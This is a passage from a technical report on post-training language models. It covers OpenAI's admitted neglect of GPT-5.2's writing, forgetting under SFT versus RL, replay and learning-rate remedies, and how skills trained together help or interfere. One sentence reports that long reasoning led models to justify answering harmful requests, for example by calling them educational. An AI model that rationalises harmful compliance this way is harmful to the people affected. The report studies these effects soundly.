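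### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as under growing pressure from Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. OpenAI presented the model as its best for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and programming.

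At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman agreed and said, "I think we just screwed that up." OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, a choice Altman still defended. He said the company had limited capacity and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

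Altman expected the future to belong mostly to very good general-purpose models, and said that even a model built for coding should write well. He also hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

This is good evidence that OpenAI neglected writing, since Altman was in a position to know where the effort had gone. It is not evidence that training on code damaged the model's writing. To show that, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.2 with a version trained on the same writing data but less coding data. The writing could also have suffered from both neglect and the rest of the training.

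The comparison with GPT-4.5 is also hard to interpret because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model that OpenAI had promoted for natural conversation and help with writing. Some of its advantage may have come from its size or pretraining, and better post-training might not have been enough for GPT-5.2 to match it. GPT-4.5 wasn't GPT-5.2's immediate predecessor either, so the complaint doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-5.1. OpenAI claimed an improvement in technical writing for GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version.

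Later OpenAI models show some signs of better writing. GPT-5.4 ranked first on Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark in spring 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, an engineer at the trading firm Jane Street says the model's communication in programming work is easier for developers to follow. A customer's praise on a launch page is weak evidence, and a good ranking for fiction is little indication of how well a model writes reports or emails. Neither compares a new model with GPT-4.5, the standard Altman set.

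### Has writing declined more generally?

*Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes an appeal from Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups, for companies that would build models with better prose. Jared Friedman, the partner who wrote the appeal, says that models have got worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics, and that the rewards used to train them for code flatten their style. In this report's terms, he is claiming interference. Friedman gives no measurements, and the appeal is meant to persuade founders that there is a gap in the market.

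Fogarty also describes a count by the firm Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and recorded how many answers contained "I'd". The share was much higher in newer models. This is a proper comparison between versions, and it confirms that their style has changed. Some readers find the new style irritating, but the count doesn't measure whether the writing is worse. In *The AI revolution is optimizing for the wrong things*, Ahmadi claims a measured decline on tests built for clients of his company, Wizard Labs, but he gives no scores and doesn't name the models, so readers can't check the claim.

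Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has written a textbook on post-training, thinks models are getting worse at writing with a strong personal voice but have become slightly better at helping with non-fiction (Interconnects, *I wrote an AI textbook*). He is surprised that they improved so little at this while their coding and mathematics went from passable to superhuman. Some of the models best known for their writing, GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, are now old.

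Lambert found that models could write a good sentence but not a good chapter. In longer passages they organised the material badly, chose confusing words and made conceptual errors, and these faults accumulated as the text grew. Fewer than 1% of the sentences in the book came from a model. The same models were excellent at checking text. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, found subtle typos throughout a 200- to 300-page manuscript.

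Lambert thinks writing is hard to improve and lacks good training data, and he doubts that developers have simply ignored it. Mathematics and code once had similar problems with accumulating errors, which RL with verifiable rewards greatly reduced, but no program can check whether a chapter is well organised. If Lambert is right, neglect is only part of the explanation, because spending more on writing would not help much until someone found a better way to score it. His account is one expert's experience with one kind of book, but it explains why writing could fail to improve even if training on code did it no harm.

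Olmo 3 got worse at open-ended chat during RL, which gives some experimental support to Friedman's explanation. But code was only one part of the RL mixture, so it may not have caused the drop.

The comparisons that come closest to measuring creative writing don't show a steady decline. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, the reasoning versions of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 ranked second and third for creative writing. On Mazur's benchmark, Opus 4.7 refused 13% of the prompts, which lowered its overall score, but the stories it did write scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6's. If Google's description is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's June update improved both coding and creative writing.

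It is therefore more plausible that models have stopped improving at long non-fiction than that their writing has got worse in general, though there is little evidence for either. The way people use the models may also explain part of the weakness. Lambert points out that a model asked for a great poem about a goldfish plans very little before writing it, whereas models reason at length before answering a hard mathematics problem. He expects that long prompts, more work before the answer and criticism from other models would improve the prose, though by much less than extra reasoning has improved mathematics.

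## Why does training on one skill damage another?

A language model uses the same weights for conversation and code. When a developer trains it on conversation and then on code, the second stage can damage its conversation skills, and nothing in the code data corrects that damage. Experiments on small, open models show how this forgetting happens and what reduces it.

### How one training step affects another skill

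Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives right answers a low probability. Each skill has its own loss. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To improve skill A, the training program moves the weights a small distance against A's gradient, gA. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If gB is the gradient for skill B, the step changes B's loss by about

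change in B's loss ≈ −η (gA · gB)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with gA = (3, 1), gB = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. A's loss changes by −0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = −1.0, so skill A improves. B's loss changes by −0.1 × (3 × (−1) + 1 × 2) = +0.1, so skill B gets slightly worse. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3, which raises B's loss by 0.3, and lowers the second weight by 0.1, which reduces B's loss by 0.2.

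When the gradients for skills A and B have a positive dot product (gA · gB > 0), training on A also improves B. Developers who train several skills together can calculate both gradients and remove the harmful part of a step, but a developer who trains on A alone never calculates gB and so can't make this correction.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small steps. If the model is already as good at B as it can be, gB is zero and the formula predicts no change, although a large step in almost any direction would make B worse. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each training step of a small network with the gradient of an older task. The steps that most changed the network's answers on the new task also tended to point in a direction that raises the old task's loss.

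The term "alignment tax" refers to the drop in other abilities after training an assistant on human preferences, and suggests that the drop comes from making the model helpful and safe. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Later experiments found similar drops after training on chemistry or arithmetic, so the problem is not specific to alignment.

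### Why RL often forgets less than SFT

In *RL's Razor* (September 2025), Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of versions by SFT and by RL, using different settings, and tested them on six older skills, including general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. As the RL versions got better at the new task, their older skills hardly changed. The SFT versions could reach similar scores on the new task, but they lost more of their older skills as they improved. The difference was largest in mathematics. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

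One experiment tested what determines the amount of forgetting, using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to label pictures of digits and clothes, and was then trained only on digits. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so there were many ways to get a perfect score. One SFT version learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

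The KL divergence between the network before and after training, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activity for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. *GFT* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small mathematics model, where SFT moved the model furthest from its starting point and led to the most forgetting. A developer can measure this divergence on the new task's prompts, without testing every old skill.

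RL tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a network is shown a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It answers "4" with a probability of 60%, "8" with 19%, "0" with 1% and "7" with 20%. If RL removes the wrong answer and scales up the others in proportion, "4" rises to 75%, "8" to about 24% and "0" to about 1%. The new network's divergence from the old one is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. SFT on labels that call every even digit 0 also teaches the network to answer correctly, but it has to raise "0" from 1% to nearly 100%, a divergence of about ln(1 / 0.01), or 4.6.

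Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution that diverges least from the starting model. Real neural networks don't meet all the assumptions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The proof also uses the divergence weighted by the tuned model's probabilities, but weighting by the starting model's probabilities predicted forgetting slightly better, at 96% against 93%.

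If staying close to the starting model limits forgetting, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples are close to what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating the correct labels closest to the small network's original answers. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a network already trained by RL did about as well as RL.

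### On-policy data or wrong answers?

Chen and colleagues compared SFT and RL on four assistant models from the Llama and Qwen families. For SFT, a much larger Llama model wrote the example answers. The table shows results for the larger two of the four models, in percentage points. In the last task, Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

| Model and new task | New task after SFT | Old skills after SFT | New task after RL | Old skills after RL |
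|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following better than RL did, but it damaged other skills more. SFT on Countdown also damaged the Llama model's conversation skills, lowering its win rate on a chat test from 41.6% to 0%, while after RL the win rate was 42.0%.

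Chen and colleagues separately tested several differences between RL and SFT. RL training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm, which doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but still forgot little in most cases.

How recently the model had written the training answers mattered more. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance and SFT used only the correct ones, the model still forgot a lot. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual score on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes much less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

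Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simple simulation where one bell curve represents the model's old knowledge and another its behaviour on the new task. SFT covers the new target partly by taking probability away from the old curve, whose overlap with the original knowledge falls by 12 percentage points. RL moves the second curve and leaves the first largely unchanged. But the result depends on the starting point. If the model has only one curve, SFT causes slightly less forgetting than RL, and if the target is far enough away, RL causes forgetting too.

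In these experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. It separated RL from SFT well but did not reliably rank the SFT versions by forgetting. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers gave a divergence of 39 and lowered performance on other skills by 34.6 points. SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 48, but a smaller drop of 28.9 points.

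RL learns from wrong answers, which ordinary SFT leaves out, but this doesn't explain why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on the chemistry questions. Models trained with RL on only right answers forgot roughly as little as those trained with full RL, while models trained on wrong answers written by another model forgot roughly as much as those trained with SFT. Wrong answers may also help in other ways. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on them keeps a model's answers varied and improves its results on problems outside the training set.

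Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the wrong-answer explanation to Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. The June 2026 version of that paper gives a different reason, that RL leaves the weights unchanged on prompts the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT keeps changing them. Skipping the hardest prompts can't be enough by itself to prevent forgetting, because one of Chen and colleagues' SFT versions left out every prompt the starting model had failed and still forgot a lot.

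Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images on seven tasks in a row, using either SFT or RL. By the end, the SFT model scored an average of 10.4 points below its best on each task, and the RL model scored 2.3 points below. But SFT used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain part of the difference. The RL model also learned some tasks less well, reaching 41.3% on questions about medical images, compared with 62.2% for the SFT model.

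### How much of the difference is the learning rate?

SFT can preserve far more of a model's old skills than these comparisons suggest. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated some of the earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step). When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, these settings produced a score 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old skills than the original settings did. They also repeated the general-knowledge training of Llama 3.1 8B, the worst case in the table above. With better settings, SFT matched RL on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

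Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have done better because they used smaller batches, which give the model more training steps in each pass.

Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that can see the example answer supplies the target probabilities. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old skills. When the new task was chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on it and lost 1.4 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The two methods were also close on tool use.

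Bar-exam questions were an exception. SFT gained 23.3 points on them and lost 9.9 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With the loss limited to 3 points, SFT could gain at most 7.3 points on the bar exam, against 18.5 for self-distillation. Self-distillation, the on-policy method, also preserved old skills over a wider range of learning rates, though it also caused severe forgetting when the rate was too high.

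Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is not necessary for learning without forgetting. This is consistent with the finding that a model forgets little during SFT when it stays close to the starting model. On-policy data makes it easier to stay close, but so can a low learning rate for some tasks.

The source of the example answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote the training examples for two student models. The Gemma student forgot much more broadly than the Qwen student, which even beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science. On-policy RL is not always enough to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models also needed large-scale pretraining and a limit on how many parameters training could change.

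### What changes inside the model

Output probabilities don't show which parts of a model have changed. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. To find the heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct relies on to answer chemistry questions, they replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered question. They identified a group, or circuit, of 297 heads, about half of those in the model.

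After two passes of SFT on science questions, 59.0% of the original heads were still part of the circuit, compared with 72.5% after RL. The RL figure had risen from 69.8% after the first pass, which suggests that RL can bring some heads back into use. With RL, the model also kept more of its older skills but learned the new task more slowly.

The RL model forgot less even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger, so KL alone did not predict forgetting here. But Shenfeld and colleagues' finding concerns divergence on the new task, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks. Their RL model also started from the SFT model, so they were comparing SFT with SFT followed by RL. The circuit was for chemistry questions, so it is only indirect evidence about the heads behind older skills. Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.52 is a stronger reason to doubt that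 KL fully explains forgetting, because they measured KL on the new task.

### Is a lost skill erased?

Several experiments show that a skill can survive even when the model no longer uses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, instead says that forgetting happens when new training overwrites the weights that held the old skill, and that only retraining can bring the skill back.

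In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), a model was trained on a set of procedures and then on a different task. Its score on 408 requests for the old procedures fell to zero. When the prompt named the right procedure without giving its steps, the model completed 69.85% of the requests. The original model, which had never learned the procedures, scored 0% with the same hint, so the hint could not have supplied the skill by itself. But the hint revealed part of the answer, so 69.85% is not an exact measure of how much of the skill survived.

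Brief retraining can also restore a lost skill, even when the new examples have little to do with it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that lost mathematical ability returned after brief training on chat answers from non-mathematical sources. Those answers are very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from scratch.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which forgetting partly reversed. They taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, then trained it only on facts about new people, which had the same kind of answers as the facts about the second group. The model soon stopped recalling facts about the first group. As training on the new people alone continued, it recalled many of those facts again, but then its recall began a slow and lasting decline.

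Palit and colleagues traced the sudden loss to a shift that affected all the facts at once. Similarly, a model that studied hundreds of people born in France would begin naming French towns for everyone. The model could still tell the old facts apart internally, but the shift hid them. Once the model had learned the new facts one by one, the shift interfered, and training reversed it. Smaller changes to individual facts built up more slowly and caused the lasting loss. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, the model forgot both steadily, without a collapse or a recovery.

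The length of training also affects how easily a lost skill can be recovered. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French at once if French data returned before that point, but much more slowly if it returned later. In experiments with an artificial grammar, the internal representation deteriorated orders of magnitude later than the behaviour changed. Two small code models from the Qwen family showed the same delay only in limited cases, so these timings may not apply to large assistants.

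Joshi and colleagues' results also suggest that some knowledge survives. Most of the losses they measured were on tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. This evidence is only suggestive because the two kinds of test covered different skills. A developer can learn more by trying better prompts and brief retraining on both the tuned model and a model that never had the skill. If the tuned model regains the skill much faster than the other model learns it, some of the skill had survived the tuning. However, users who don't know the right prompt still can't benefit from a skill that the model has stopped using.

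### What the remedies cost

Replay means continuing to train on old material alongside the new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined objective as

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed text

A larger λ protects old skills more strongly. The developer doesn't need the original training data, because the model can write the replayed text itself. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, it produced text like that used in pretraining, including scientific summaries and Python code.

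The researchers trained this model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge. Adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on replayed text that the model had generated itself, almost removed the loss. Replaying Olmo 3's pretraining data as ordinary training text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model also had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text. With the KL penalty, the same data limited forgetting as well as the model's own text did.

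Replay takes extra computing and can leave less room for new learning. Marek and colleagues compared two very small models as they learned more Spanish. The one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had little spare capacity and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Under a strong penalty, some small or heavily trained models never reached the target for the new language. This could matter for assistants that run on phones or laptops, because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

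Lai and colleagues tested replay on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned three tasks in a row. When old examples made up 25% of the data, average forgetting fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but the score on the newest task also fell, from 67.6% to 64.5%. With RL and no replay, forgetting was only 0.4 points and the score on the newest task was 72.8%.

Replay can also help in RL, where models forget how to solve some of the problems they once solved. In one run described in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), the model solved about 500 problems at some point but later got about 190 of them wrong. Reviewing solved problems cut this to about 155 without reducing the number it learned to solve. Keeping even a little old data can make a lost skill easier to recover. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) removed all or most examples of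 moves for a king in check partway through training small chess models. Models that kept 3% of these examples later needed only a quarter as much training to recover the skill as models that kept none, though only a few models kept the 3%.

Unlike the KL penalty in replay, the one in ordinary RL applies to prompts from the new task. It had little effect on forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Lai and colleagues found that removing it hardly changed scores on the tasks they trained on, but made training unstable. One test measured whether the model describes objects that are not in a picture. When the model reasoned before answering, its score fell from 86.6% to 74.2% after training without the penalty, but rose to 88.5% after training with it. The penalty may therefore protect abilities that the main tests don't cover.

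Training only a few parameters, as LoRA does, protects against forgetting less consistently. In CapTrack, LoRA reduced both learning and forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. For the robot models in *Simple Recipe Works*, LoRA was an important part of avoiding forgetting.

Lowering the learning rate slows training. Marek and colleagues found that, once the rate is fairly low, halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result. Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest why the slower training can still be worthwhile. Each step moves the weights partly in a consistent direction and partly at random, depending on which examples were chosen. Over t steps at learning rate η, the consistent movement is proportional to η × t and the random movement to η × √t.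 With a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many steps, the consistent movement stays the same and the random movement halves. In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, the random movement eventually destroyed the old representations. Replay can avoid the delay, since Marek and colleagues used it to train at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

Finding good settings also takes computing power, because the developer has to retest old skills after each trial. Joshi and colleagues found that testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same settings as testing all nine skills. They also tried a search that needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but the settings it chose for the bar exam scored 2.7 points below the best on a combined measure of learning and retention.

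## When do skills trained together help or hinder each other?

Training on one skill can improve or damage another. Training in mathematics, programming or science often improves the other two, while tool use and conversation usually need training of their own. But the same two skills can help each other in one experiment and hinder each other in another, depending on the starting model, the training method and the order of training.

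### Does better mathematics carry over to other tasks?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models to see whether gains in mathematics carry over. They compared each model with the one it was built from:

transferability index = (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

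If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most gains in mathematics fail to carry over to other tasks, though the failures are mostly on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. All nine SFT models in their main comparison got worse at these tasks, but eight improved on other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming. All five RL models improved on the other reasoning tasks, and four also improved on the tasks that need little reasoning.

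These models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems with either SFT or RL. SFT used example answers written by a larger Qwen model, while RL rewarded correct final answers.

| Average score | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
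| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Formatting probably explains part of the large drop after SFT. On a test of telling facts from invented claims, the SFT model scored 2.3%, far below chance, so the grading program probably could not parse many of its answers. SFT also spread habits of mathematical reasoning to tasks that don't need them. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its word choices departed from the base model's preferences at 158 points, compared with 14 for the RL model.

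A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference mainly to on-policy training. Supervised training also carries over better to other skills when the model learns from its own text. This agrees with the evidence that on-policy training limits forgetting.

SFT on another model's answers can also improve skills outside the training data, if training lasts long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked answers. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer. After eight passes, the model had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction-following. Early in training, its answers became very long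 and several scores fell, but later the answers shortened and the scores recovered.

Repetition mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training steps, a model trained with eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 61.7% on a mathematics competition, while one pass through 20,000 problems gave 48.0%. The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. Training on worked answers to Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the science score to 53.0%, perhaps because the model learned to check its work and try another approach.

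These gains depended on model size and data quality. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and training on a dataset of poorer mathematics answers lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score to 20.4%. Long reasoning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, because the reasoning produced justifications for answering, such as that the purpose was educational.

RL does not guarantee transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL models of up to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. On average, the RL models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. One programming model gained about 30 points on code and lost 23 on other subjects. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model themselves, training on mathematics or programming improved the other but did not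 help with law, finance or medicine. They suggest that a gain carries over when the new task needs a similar kind of reasoning.

### Which skills help one another?

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examines the effects between skills more fully. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on 14 million examples. They then used RL to train five copies on one domain each and a sixth copy on all five domains together.

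| RL training | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFBench (instructions) | BFCL v3 (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 70.4 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 50.3 |
| Programming | 55.2 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 50.6 |
| Science | 56.4 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| Instructions | 60.5 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
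| Tool use | 54.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| All five | 73.4 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 |

Training on any one of mathematics, programming and science improved scores in the other two. Training on mathematics raised the science score more than training on science did, perhaps because the science test depends more on calculation and logic than on scientific knowledge. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. For example, training on programming added 3.9 points on AIME, which is only about one problem.

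Tool-use scores stayed near 50% after training on any one of the other four domains, because none of them involves calling a tool and reading the result. Yet the model trained on all five domains scored slightly higher on tool use than the tool-use specialist. Tool tasks made up only about 12% of the mixed data, so the mixed model probably saw fewer than a third as many as the specialist. Reasoning practice seems to help with tool use once the model is also learning how to call tools.

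The scores in the table show little interference, but another test in *To Mix or To Merge* shows a drawback of mixing. The researchers asked each model to reread its reasoning and judge whether its answers were right. The average judging score was 83.3 before RL and 91.1 for the tool-use specialist, but only 58.1 for the model trained on all the skills together.

Some apparent transfer may be the recovery of a skill the model already had. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on one domain at a time. Its mathematics score rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics, 24.2 after logic puzzles about who is lying, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after other puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included so much mathematics that almost any practice at reasoning was enough to recover the skill. The logic score, by contrast,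 rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but only to between 26% and 33% after training on the other domains.

Whether skills help each other also depends on the form of the training data. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* separated plain code from code mixed with explanations and mathematics. Plain code improved programming but did not, by itself, improve difficult mathematics. When the training budget was fixed, it could even hinder mathematics.

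### Why do skills interfere?

Mixed RL trains on several domains at once and adds their gradients. In the earlier two-weight example, the gradients were gA = (3, 1) and gB = (−1, 2), and the learning rate was 0.1. A step along A's gradient alone lowers A's loss by 1.0, and a step along B's alone lowers B's by 0.5. A step along their sum, (2, 3), lowers A's loss by 0.9 and B's by 0.4. Both skills still improve, but more slowly than they would alone.

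The conflict gets worse when one gradient is much larger. If B's gradient were (−10, 20), the sum would be (−7, 21), and A's loss would not fall. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found large differences in gradient size when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in equal shares. The gradient for programming was up to nearly four times as long as the one for mathematics (15 times in squared length).

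A large gradient would do no harm if it meant that the model had more to learn from the task, but programming had a large gradient and one of the smallest gains in reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model more on the tasks with larger gradients, its average score on the four tasks fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. They could not explain the differences in gradient size by reward, prompt length or answer length.

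Longer answers can still outweigh shorter ones in a mixed run if the training program averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, because a 4,000-token solution then counts as much as twenty 200-token replies. A developer can avoid this by averaging within each answer or each domain first.

Skills also differ in how long the best answers are. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics answers with and without the long reasoning preceding them. Trained with the reasoning, the model scored 66.0% on competition mathematics, against 17.0% without it. But the model trained without the reasoning followed instructions better, at 71.7% against 68.9%, and an automatic scorer rated its chat replies higher. The same happened with two other base models.

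Skills also differ in how much randomness suits them. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, while a good chat reply can take many forms. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. RL on mathematics tends to lower entropy, while RL on chat tends to raise it. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that this difference in entropy affects what a model can learn next.

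### Does the order of training matter?

In sequential RL, which trains on one domain after another, the order can greatly change the result. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and chat in both orders. When mathematics came first, the final chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. When chat came first, the final mathematics score was only 1.3 points below that of a model trained only on mathematics.

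Cai and colleagues call this effect rigidity. It differs from forgetting because both figures concern the skill the model learned last. Training on mathematics had lowered the model's entropy, so it tried fewer kinds of reply during chat training and had less variety to learn from. Training on chat first left the model more likely to explore.

Forgetting had the opposite pattern. Mathematics training damaged earlier chat skills more than chat training damaged earlier mathematics skills. A developer therefore has to choose whether the model learns chat less well or loses more of it later. The better choice differed between two models.

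| Training | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Llama: mathematics | Llama: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |

For Qwen, training on chat first gave slightly better results on both skills. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same order almost eliminated its chat ability (one of the chat tests allows negative scores). Changing the proportions in the mixture did not remove the conflict either. A Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat still did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

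Yang and colleagues tested every sequence of two training domains chosen from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Science performance suffered most from later training on another domain. The table shows the change in points relative to a model trained only on the named skill.

| Skill and other domain | Other domain trained afterwards | Other domain trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Science, with mathematics | −12.9 | +2.5 |
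| Mathematics, with science | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Logic, with science | −5.1 | −7.6 |
| Mathematics, with puzzles | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Logic, with mathematics | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Training on mathematics before science was better for both skills. Science training damaged logic in either order. The 2.5-point gain for science could easily be noise on a small test, but the 12.9-point drop, from 38.3% to 25.4%, is too large to be noise.

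The science result seems to contradict *To Mix or To Merge*, in which mathematics training raised science scores. Yang and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, but the starting models probably explain much of the difference. They began with a base model that scored about 10% on four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of what it learned from science training may therefore have been how to answer in the required form, which later mathematics training could disrupt. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had already learned to answer such questions during SFT.

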